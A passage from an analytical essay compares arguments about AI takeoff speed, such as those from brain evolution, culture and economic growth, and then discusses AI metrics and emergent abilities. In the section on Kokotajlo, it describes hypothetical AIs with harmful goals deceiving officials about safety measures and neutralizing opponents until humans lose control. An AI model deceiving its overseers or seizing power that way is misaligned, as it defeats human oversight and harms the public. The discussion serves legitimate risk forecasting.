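Culture can also change its own thresholds. In *Game-Changing Innovations*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016) simulated groups that occasionally make a major invention, which makes related tools possible. The number of tools levels off when losses balance inventions. Very rarely, an invention changes that balance, for example by increasing the food supply or, like writing, by making knowledge harder to lose. In the simplest version, the number of tools depends on the square of population size, so an invention that raises population by half eventually produces 2.25 times as many tools. If people can also combine major inventions, the relevant part of the toolkit grows about fivefold. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* finds similarly disproportionate effects when separate populations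 meet and combine their tools.

These simulations produce long plateaus and sudden bursts without any change in climate or biology. Kolodny and colleagues therefore warn against treating a burst of new artefacts as evidence of a biological change, such as the mutation Klein proposed.

The models predict different population histories. In Kremer's model, growth keeps speeding up as the population gets larger. In a model with two stable states, growth speeds up during a transition, then slows as the population approaches its new level. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns in radiocarbon dates from eight regions. They smoothed the dates over 200 years, estimated when each region's main expansion occurred, and compared population size with growth from one 30-year step to the next.

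The main shifts came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 years ago in Europe and 2,300 years ago in Australia, where people were foragers. During these expansions, growth tended to increase with population size, as it did during the industrial revolution. But growth also rose and fell in five to ten waves per region. This pattern supports feedback between people and ideas, but looks more like a series of local transitions than one worldwide hyperbola.

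The method allowed for at most one main shift in each region, so it could not detect several. Lima and colleagues also had to leave out nine of the 17 regions, mostly because the available dates looked unreliable, and they call their analysis exploratory. A better test would combine population estimates with independent evidence of technology from the same places. If population and ideas drive each other's growth, increases in each should tend to follow increases in the other.

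### Rates over short and long intervals

Some of the contrast between slow fossils and fast history comes from how researchers calculate rates. Philip Gingerich showed in 1983 that measured rates of evolution tend to be higher over shorter intervals, because changes partly cancel out over longer ones. Suppose a trait goes up or down by 1% at random in each generation. After 100 generations it will typically be about 10% from where it started, an average of 0.1% per generation. After 2,500 generations it will be about 50% away, or 0.02% per generation. The trait has behaved the same way throughout, but its measured rate is 50 times lower over 2,500 generations than over one.

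The effect can be large. Short-term and long-term rates of change in brain size differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Similarly, Kolodny and colleagues note that whether technological change looks steady or sudden depends partly on the time scale and on how finely researchers divide it.

This matters for the population figures because the average growth rate for foragers covers almost two million years, while the rate for farmers covers less than 10,000. The first interval is about 200 times as long, and the farmers' growth rate is about 190 times as high. If population had wandered at random, the difference in interval length alone would make farming populations seem to grow about 14 times as fast, leaving a real increase of about 13 times. If the foraging population had risen and fallen around a fixed level, the interval lengths could account for the entire difference. Foragers would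 then have had to go through enormous booms and crashes, which two population estimates from before 10,000 BC cannot rule out.

Comparing intervals of similar length avoids the problem. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado doubled about every 1,700 years over 7,000 years, not much slower than the doubling every 1,230 years calculated for the farming era. Much of the apparent jump in growth at the start of farming may therefore come from averaging forager growth over such a long time, though one region after the last ice age may not represent all earlier foragers. The industrial acceleration is much clearer when the intervals are equal. World population grew about 1.7-fold in the 250 years before 1750 and roughly eightfold in the 250 years after.

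## The takeoff arguments and the measure each relies on

People on opposite sides of the takeoff debate often agree about what happened to humans. They disagree about AI partly because they start from different measures, and many also switch measures between premise and conclusion. For example, someone may start with a premise about brain size and draw a conclusion about the power of a whole civilization.

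### Brain growth as a sign of rising returns

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how much ability a mind gains by investing in its own improvement. An AI that redesigns itself could keep improving if these returns stay high, because each improvement would help it find the next, but it would stall if they shrank quickly. Yudkowsky uses human evolution as part of his evidence that the returns stay high.

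He thinks humans and chimpanzees differ mostly in how their brains work, and he does not argue that a brain four times as large is four times as capable. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster.

Yudkowsky's argument is instead about how bodies use energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little reproductive benefit, or extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps in the immune system. But brains grew, and Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue became more worthwhile as brains became better organized. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes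 cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

The returns in this argument are measured in reproductive success. A larger brain has to improve thinking, and better thinking has to produce more descendants. Brain growth suggests that the two effects together increased reproductive success, but not by how much, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He mainly uses brain growth to reject the view that each step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since human evolution needed a fourfold increase in brain size, not a hundredfold one.

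He also sees no sign that each improvement took much longer than the last. On his reading, brain size rose steadily or with moderate acceleration, which fits the fossil trend. He accepts that stronger selection on brains could explain the acceleration, but a standard result in genetics limits how far the benefit of each mutation can have fallen. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s in a population of N, then approximately:

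chance of spreading to everyone = 2 × s

generations needed = 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the benefits had kept shrinking, brain evolution would have slowed almost to a halt.

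An obvious objection is that brains do not seem to have grown in the past 100,000 years, although brains can improve without growing. Yudkowsky concedes that returns may have levelled off, either because better thinking no longer produced more descendants or because more tissue no longer improved thinking much. Difficult births could also have limited head size, though he doubts that humans are right at that limit.

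The timing of the plateau is a bigger problem for using fitness as a guide to AI. Selection for larger brains had apparently weakened long before farming, science and industry made thinking so economically valuable. If fitness and economic value can differ this much, the plateau does not show that AI progress will level off, but the earlier growth is also weak evidence that extra intelligence will be valuable in AI. Yudkowsky himself points out that if people preferred mates who seemed slightly cleverer, a small mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive reward, which an AI working on a scientific problem would not receive.

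Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt takeoff also depends on a feedback loop that human evolution lacked. People invented agriculture and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects it to improve much faster than humans did. That depends on whether AI gets better at AI research faster than the remaining problems get harder, which we can't learn from fossil skulls.

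### A threshold inferred from results

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat brain size as the cause and human achievements as the effect. They compare the threshold they infer to that of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it produces more.

The same comparison shows that a threshold does not determine the speed of the change that follows. According to Yudkowsky, each neutron in the first reactor, in 1942, led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Human development also had slow steps, such as raising children and spreading skills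 between groups. If *Homo sapiens* crossed a threshold when the species first appeared, farming began almost 290,000 years after that threshold.

The supplement also compares brain size, a property of one person, with a Moon landing, which requires a civilization. The engineers who built the rocket had brains no larger than those of people who lived before farming. The gap in achievements could therefore come from a threshold in individual thinking, in communication or in the number of people sharing ideas.

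Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. AI might instead cross a threshold when it gains better long-term memory or the ability to build smarter AI. The human example is then mainly evidence that thresholds in intelligence can exist, and the case that AI has a particular threshold ahead of it has to come from AI research.

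The supplement mentions that a model three or four times larger might be enough, as with human and chimpanzee brains, though it says a new design might be needed instead. AI Impacts doubts that adding hardware alone would cause a jump. If more hardware brought outsized gains cheaply, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they approached human-level AI. A jump would then need another cause, such as a new algorithm that suddenly made extra hardware more valuable.

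### Selecting for usefulness

Christiano argues that chimpanzees did not evolve under strong pressure to make technology, do science or build up culture, so simple changes that natural selection did not favour might have made them much better at these things. Natural selection also does not favour traits for their future benefits. Passing on knowledge may help a group enormously over many generations while doing little for the individual who passes it on.

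He concludes that evolving species change smoothly on the measure evolution selects for but can change very quickly on others. He thinks human technology is similar, since features that nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly. This changing selection pressures argument leads him to expect the usefulness of AI systems to improve fairly smoothly, because developers will be trying to make them useful.

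AI Impacts infers that if someone had selected for human-like success all along, there would probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that resembled humans but were somewhat less capable. It also questions whether humans were unusually good at what evolution did select for, which was prospering physically and socially in the short term. The genetic evidence gives this doubt some support, because it does not show that human ancestors outnumbered chimpanzees for most of the past two million years. By population size, a rough measure of reproductive success, there was no early human takeoff.

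Christiano moves from a premise about fitness to a conclusion about usefulness, and he justifies the switch by saying that evolution selects for fitness while developers select for usefulness. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also argues that this difference in targets is what matters, whether or not developers search more skilfully than evolution. Relying on the difference in targets makes the argument harder to refute by pointing out that people make mistakes. But the argument still depends on developers selecting for the kind of usefulness that will determine AI's effect on the world.

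### What developers might overlook

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and that developers will keep finding the equivalent changes to AI. He gives the first claim a probability of roughly 50% and the second roughly 30%.

For the first, he considers why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. His estimates of which explanation matters most are, in his own words, "very very rough":

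| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution did not select for it directly | 45% | Deliberate selection could make progress smoother |
| It is of little use without strong general and social skills | 40% | Its value could rise abruptly once those skills are in place |
| It is too complex to evolve without those skills | 15% | AI could acquire it quickly once those skills are in place |

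Only the first row clearly supports Christiano. In the other two rows, progress could be abrupt even if developers had aimed for the right skill from the start.

Ngo has doubts about developers partly because AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. He also suspects that nobody would have predicted the benefits of cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. AI researchers do have humans as an example, but he notes that they still understand little about how human intelligence works.

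An overlooked idea could have a larger effect if developers found it after computing power had grown. Suppose the idea triples a system's performance for a given amount of computing power. It would add 2 units of performance to a system that had 1, and 200 units to a system that had 100. The larger gain supports Ngo's concern if absolute performance determines AI's effect on the world. On a logarithmic scale, however, the two gains are the same size, so AI Impacts' method would count them as the same number of years of progress if the past trend was exponential.

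Ngo's most direct challenge to Christiano is that developers may in practice train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Broad ability would then be a by-product, and by Christiano's own reasoning, by-products can improve suddenly. Progress might still be smoother because people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. An AI that can do most of a job is useful if a person does the rest, while a wild animal has to manage everything itself.

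In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that the path to general intelligence should look somewhat different if people aim for it, but denied that this makes smooth progress the default. He argued that human evolution shows that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up many new abilities at once, and that the same could happen with AI, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also argued that an earlier system with 95% of the necessary technology might have less than 10% of the eventual impact, and gave chimpanzees as an example.

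The example is a good objection to assuming that similar designs have similar effects, but it compares brains with present-day human impact. Much of the difference in impact arose within the past 100,000 years, without any known increase in brain size.

### Individual minds and accumulated knowledge

AI Impacts doubts that cleverer individuals explain human success. The group says the argument from human origins would be stronger if individual humans proved far superior to apes on specific cognitive measures, and if that superiority explained human success better than a new ability to share innovations does. The experiments with apes and children only partly support the first condition, since the toddlers' clear lead was in social tasks.

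Yudkowsky discusses a similar objection, that the Moon landing exaggerates the difference between individual human and chimpanzee brains because there are many more humans and they communicate much better. The more of the gap in achievement that population and writing explain, the less individual brains explain. If learning to share knowledge was a threshold that can be crossed only once, AI could not repeat that gain.

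He replies that humans may have only just crossed it. People cannot transfer a complete skill from one mind to another or make thousands of copies of an Einstein, but AI systems might be able to do both. He admits that the later gains could still be smaller than the first, since going from no sharing to 1% sharing might matter more than going from 1% to 99%. The human record cannot settle this, because no society has had perfect sharing.

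Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, quantifies the role of culture. The "sharp left turn" means a sudden growth in AI abilities that the AI's good behaviour does not keep up with. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. In most animals, death erases nearly all of this learning, and only genetic change carries over. If human culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of it, each generation keeps about 120,000 updates for every step of genetic evolution. Accumulated knowledge could then grow suddenly even if individual brains improved smoothly.

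Pope argues that AI has no similar untapped source of rapid progress. Developers put most of their computing power into training large models, which already learn from human culture. They do not run billions of learning steps, delete the result and make one small adjustment before starting again. He still thinks a fast takeoff could come from AI that speeds up AI research or gathers its own training data, but he regards these as separate mechanisms that need their own evidence.

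His calculation shows how powerful culture could be, but not how quickly it became that powerful. Even after hominins came to rely on cumulative culture, the highest number of techniques in a toolmaking sequence took about 440,000 years to double, only about four times as fast as brain volume did. Stone tools are a narrow measure of culture, but a fourfold difference is far short of a 100,000-fold acceleration. The ability to pass on knowledge does not seem to have been enough to produce that acceleration by itself.

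In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes suggests that for knowledge to grow, people must produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them. He says Pope explains the sharing but leaves out the selection and the open-ended building. A group of mathematicians locked in a room for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available AI could not do all of this to any significant degree, and he expected a major change once it could. He guessed that the change would happen more gradually than over a single training run.

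Byrnes noted that AI systems had not yet proved long-standing mathematical conjectures. They have since done so, but mathematics is a favourable case because software can check a formal proof. Byrnes was more interested in fields without such a check, such as military strategy or running a business. If AI acquires good judgement in one field after another, it might have no single counterpart to the human transition to cumulative culture.

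### Growth rates of whole economies

Hanson uses the growth rate of the world economy as the measure in both his premise and his conclusion. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their exchanges beginning in 2008, he says that no more than three bursts of innovation have substantially changed that rate. He thinks AI could start another period of faster growth. Yudkowsky forecasts a doubling time of between a month and a year.

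The growth figures calculated earlier for farming and industry produce almost the same range. Dividing the 15-year doubling time of world product by the size of a past acceleration gives:

| Past acceleration | Size | Doubling time if AI repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, by population | 190-fold | 29 days |
| Industry, by population | 17-fold | 11 months |
| Industry, switching from population to product | 80-fold | 10 weeks |

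Even within Hanson's approach, switching from population to product changes the forecast for a repeat of industrialization from 11 months to ten weeks. Yudkowsky thinks any such range is too precise for the evidence. He also complains that people choose different historical comparisons, such as extrapolating from computer chips, and get different answers with no way to decide between them.

The world could grow faster without one AI taking control of it. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanges, Hanson observes that the winners' advantage differed greatly between past transitions. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, while the gains from farming and industry spread more widely, mainly because competitors could learn from each other. His example of a small team with a head start is Douglas Engelbart's group. Engelbart set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people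 build better tools. His group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson argues that a few brilliant ideas are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community.

Yudkowsky replies that farming is too modest a comparison and that the arrival of human brains is a better one. His measure is therefore the power of a new kind of mind rather than growth rates. In 2021 he said he expected world output to stay roughly on trend until an AI abruptly ended the human economy, partly because regulation would slow the adoption of earlier systems. If he is right, neither the growth rates Hanson uses nor the output measure Christiano uses to define a gradual takeoff would give much warning.

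### The same facts with a different result

The conclusion of the threshold argument depends heavily on the choice of measure. The argument's premise is that hominin brains gradually tripled in size. The table assumes that whatever accompanied this tripling would also accompany a tripling in the size of an AI model, and it changes only the result being measured.

| Result | With small brains | With large brains | Ratio | Forecast for an AI three times as large |
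|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have walked on the Moon | 0 | 12 | Infinite | A leap to something entirely new |
| Population | 10,000 | 8.3 billion | 830,000 | An enormous leap |
| Most techniques in a toolmaking sequence | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | Somewhat more than proportional improvement |
| Correct answers on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 1 | No improvement |

A reader who starts with the Moon will predict a sudden takeoff, and one who starts with toolmaking will predict gradual improvement. (The small-brained figures for population and toolmaking are for early hominins, and the other two are for chimpanzees.)

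The forecasts from the top two rows overstate the role of brain growth. Population grew about 400-fold from Hanson's early estimate of 10,000 to the start of farming, and roughly 2,000-fold after that. That is nearly 9 doublings before farming and 11 after it, so more than half of the doublings happened after brains had stopped growing.

The bottom two rows are not reliable either. Stone tools don't show most of what people can do, and the physical tests compared chimpanzees with toddlers. The pattern is still informative, because the ratios are small for results close to what an individual can do and very large for results that accumulate across many people and generations.

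### The step from humans to AI

Many arguments from human origins tacitly assume the rule in that demonstration, which is that an increase in some input will have the same effect for AI as it had for humans. Humans transformed most of the planet only after better brains had led to better learning, learning had built up into culture, and culture had supported larger populations. Each step took time, and there is no reason AI must go through the same steps at the same relative speeds.

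Some differences between humans and AI favour a slower takeoff and others a faster one. AI begins with much of human culture in its training data, so it does not have to spend hundreds of thousands of years accumulating it. Pope argues that this removes one possible source of a sudden jump. But developers can copy a finished AI system almost immediately, whereas humans needed thousands of years to multiply. AI Impacts replies that copying alone should not cause a jump, because the copies usually replace many copies of slightly worse software. That reply holds only if the previous system was just slightly worse at the work that matters.

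| Argument | Measure in the premise | Measure in the conclusion | What its defenders need to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: rising returns | Brain size, as a sign of fitness | Speed of AI self-improvement | AI gets better at AI research faster than the research gets harder |
| If Anyone Builds It: threshold | Brain size and human achievements | Abilities of AI | A comparable threshold still lies ahead of AI |
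| Christiano: selection | What evolution favours | Usefulness of AI | Developers select for the abilities that determine AI's impact |
| AI Impacts: group intelligence | Success of human groups | Likelihood of a jump in AI | Better individual minds explain little of human success |
| Pope: culture | Knowledge kept between generations | Abilities of AI | No similar bottleneck remains in AI development |
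| Hanson: growth modes | Growth rate of the world economy | Growth rate of the world economy | A few past transitions are a guide to the next |

Christiano and Yudkowsky could test part of their disagreement by comparing successive AI systems. The results would support Christiano if slightly less capable systems consistently achieved slightly less in real work, and Yudkowsky if they achieved almost nothing until one more improvement made them useful in many fields at once. The comparison would have to use the same tasks throughout and include some that the weaker systems can partly do.

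## Measurements of AI: which quantities match the four human measures

To apply a lesson from human evolution to AI, a forecaster has to decide which AI quantities correspond to brain size, cognition, population and ecological impact. The table lists a proposed match for each measure and the main way that match fails.

| Human measure | Closest AI quantities | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Parameters, training compute | Compute also reflects how much a model has learned from |
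| Cognitive ability | Test scores, length of tasks AI can finish | AI starts with human culture |
| Population | Running copies, inference capacity | Developers can make copies at once |
| Ecological impact | Revenue, output, energy use, power over events | AI could gain power without large numbers |

### Where each match fails

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, roughly comparable to the connections in a brain. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common approximation links the two, counting text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

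training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

If developers triple both a model's number of parameters and the amount of text it is trained on, training compute rises ninefold. A brain three times as large could therefore correspond to three times the parameters or nine times the compute. Parameters are the closer match, because a skull shows how large a brain was but not how much its owner had learned.

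Neither number reflects better training methods. Tom Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy therefore uses effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the quality of the software. In his illustration, one operation with 2025 software might do as much as ten with 2020 software. The nearest human equivalent is better organization in a brain of the same size, which leaves little trace in fossils.

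Cognitive ability in apes and humans has no natural unit, and neither do AI test scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. Because the unit is time, a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time they took.

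The horizon still depends on the tasks used to measure it. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its two-hour tasks are ones a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

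Language models also learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone tests them. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading the internet. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of that chapter, asked why an AI would reach human level without having read most of it already. Language models have in fact done the reading first. Even their early scores draw on that writing, so no stage of human evolution matches them well.

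Copies of an AI are the nearest equivalent of a population, but they can multiply much faster than people. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. In an invented example, chips train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. At the same efficiency, they could then generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day, though real chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Someone who produced ten tokens a second for an eight-hour day would produce 288,000, so 450 billion equals the daily output of about 1.6 million people. At Hanson's foraging growth rate, a population of 10,000 would take about 1.7 million years to reach that size.

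The number of copies also depends on how developers use their chips. They can run many copies of a small model, fewer copies of a large one, or use more computation per task for each copy. Inference capacity, the total computing power available for running models, is a steadier measure. It grows as companies buy chips and build data centres. Replacing an old model with a new one on the same chips can suddenly change the ability of the copies without changing inference capacity.

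Of the four human measures, impact has the least certain match in AI. Revenue and economic output measure what people pay for, and energy use measures AI's physical scale but not what it achieves. Power over events is closest to what the argument from human origins is about, but it has no unit and need not depend on how many AIs there are. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and acts as the power behind a political faction. Its revenue and energy use could be negligible on a world scale.

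### Three definitions of takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff by capability, from human-level AI to AI that is radically more intelligent than people. As *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He expresses its speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improvement

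At what he calls the crossover, the AI starts to supply most of the effort, and the feedback loop takes hold. The ratio helps explain what could make takeoff fast, but neither effort nor difficulty has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate a date from it.

Christiano measures takeoff by world output. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He calls output a good barometer for AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

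A takeoff that is slow by this definition could still feel very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can fully substitute for people and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows 3% a year, and sets human output to 100 in the year AI catches up.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
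| 0 | 1 | 90 | 4% |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, then doubles again in year 5, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Yet only four years before the one-year doubling, the economy is growing by 6%, a rate some countries have reached without advanced AI.

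If AI can replace people in only some kinds of work, output may rise little even when AI improves a lot. For example, suppose a basket of goods costs $100, and half of that goes to things AI can make. If AI makes those things ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys about twice as much. Output is only about 10% higher in the second case, even though the things AI makes are a thousand times cheaper than in the first.

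Temporary declines can also make a rule based on doublings wrongly indicate an abrupt takeoff. World output fell between 1100 and 1300, then doubled in the next 300 years. This can appear to be an abrupt takeoff because output had not doubled over the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had already doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200, so Kokotajlo, who checked the historical record for AI Impacts, did not count this as a true case.

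Davidson measures the share of cognitive work that AI could take over. He defines takeoff as beginning when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ending when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. This measure combines cognition with population, because AI must be good enough for the tasks and there must be enough computing power to replace everyone doing them. It leaves out how quickly organizations actually adopt AI.

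Davidson estimates the time from 20% to full automation by comparing how much more effective compute full automation requires with how fast effective compute grows. His best guess is that it requires 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute in the largest training run grew about threefold a year, that increase would take eight years. His best guess falls to five years once he accounts for AI speeding up research and the economy. When he varies all the assumptions together, the median is about three years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

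The measured length of takeoff also depends on which tasks are counted. For the same simulated AI progress, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 4.3 years for tasks in AI software and hardware research and 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy. AI may start automating its own research well before it automates 20% of other work, so takeoff measured by research tasks would begin earlier and last longer.

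### Kokotajlo's case against output

Kokotajlo objects to using economic output to measure AI takeoff. He argues that the date that matters to people trying to prevent a disaster is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could cause both that loss and an economic boom, but different abilities might cause each, with different delays. He thinks it reasonably likely that the point of no return would come before economic growth noticeably sped up.

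Many of his scenarios depend on AI being expensive at first and slow to change the economy. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. To transform the economy, AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. Gaining political influence could be much faster. An AI with harmful goals might only need to persuade officials that its safety measures work and that critics are paranoid. In another scenario, rival powers don't sell their best AI, so economic output does not reflect what AI can do.

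Kokotajlo's main historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. In Roodman's data, world output still seemed to be on its old trend at that point, and growth picked up substantially only around 1850. This is good evidence that a change in who holds power may not show up in a world total such as output. It is weaker evidence about the likely speed of AI takeoff, since the conquests took about two centuries and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

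He would instead judge how slow a takeoff is by five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- Smaller AI failures have given people a chance to learn.
- The important AI systems differ from each other.
- Many more people are worried about the risk.
- Many projects, not just a few, are making progress.
- New technology is already changing the world quickly and in strange ways.

These conditions and Christiano's definition can classify the same takeoff differently. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people see years of profitable AI and several warnings before the point of no return, so takeoff is slow by his standard. But businesses take years to adopt the technology, and growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300%. In another, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too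 expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralize its opponents. People lose control long before output has doubled over four years.

One reply is that output is concrete and easy to measure, while people might recognize a point of no return only after passing it. Kokotajlo prefers a definition that captures what matters, even if it is vague. That preference is reasonable for deciding what to worry about, but forecasters cannot test his definition until someone specifies details such as how much worry counts as enough.

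Critics could also argue that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come before any disaster. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require automating 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do enough to cause a point of no return. The 30% figure is illustrative, and his answer assumes that the dangerous tasks are not among the last that AI masters. He considers the market value of leading AI projects a significantly better proxy than economic output. Share prices can rise on expected profits long before those profits affect the economy.

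Christiano's reasoning still gives output some value as a warning, because he expects AI that could produce 50% annual growth to arrive years before AI that could produce 100%. But the weaker systems will show up in output only if companies deploy them widely, so detecting them before then will require tests of the AI itself.

### How scoring turns steady progress into a jump

Tests can give earlier warnings than output, but they can also make progress look more sudden than it is. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Researchers could not predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of scoring method creates most of these apparent jumps.

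Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with the same probability, and errors are independent, then:

chance of a perfect answer = (chance of getting one token right)^(number of tokens)

The table applies this to answers of five and 20 tokens.

| Tokens right | Perfect 5-token answers | Perfect 20-token answers | Average errors in 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
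| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

When the share of tokens a model gets right rises from 50% to 80%, the model makes 60% fewer errors, but its score on long answers barely rises above zero. A further rise to 95% eliminates only half as many errors but raises the score by 35 percentage points. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 70% of tokens right would probably score exactly zero.

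Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication and addition. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of requiring perfection, scores for the same answers rose smoothly with model size. When they added more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

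All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A proof with one false step is invalid, so people who need proofs may experience a real jump in usefulness while the error rate falls steadily. Someone tracking the error rate would have expected that jump.

The task lengths METR measures can grow quickly for a similar reason. If an AI has a 98% chance of completing each hour's worth of human work without a fatal mistake, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 34 hours. At 99%, the length is 69 hours. Halving the failure rate doubles the task length, just as it doubles how long a copied skill survives. Real failures are less random than this, though. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that it lacked particular skills and also made occasional mistakes.

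### Abilities that really do appear suddenly

Later research found jumps that remain under better scoring methods. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared test scores with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two multiple-choice tests, performance improved only after the loss fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared with two continuous scoring methods.

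The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps. Their formula divides the full range of scores by the typical step between one model and the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, which is below their threshold even though the score rises from 20% to 90% between the last two models.

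Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both sides' evidence. They trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random starting conditions among models of the same size, and tested them on adding longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes, some models had learned to do this and others had not, and the two groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. Above a minimum size, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance even though the probability of success had risen gradually.

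*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the missing ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found discontinuous changes inside models.

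Most of this evidence comes from small models and narrow skills. A broad ability that depends on thousands of these skills could still improve smoothly, because the model would learn them at different times. The findings are still relevant to human origins, because the human lineage is comparable to a single training run. Even clear evidence of a leap in that lineage would not show whether the probability of a leap had risen suddenly or gradually.

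### Recent progress on each measure

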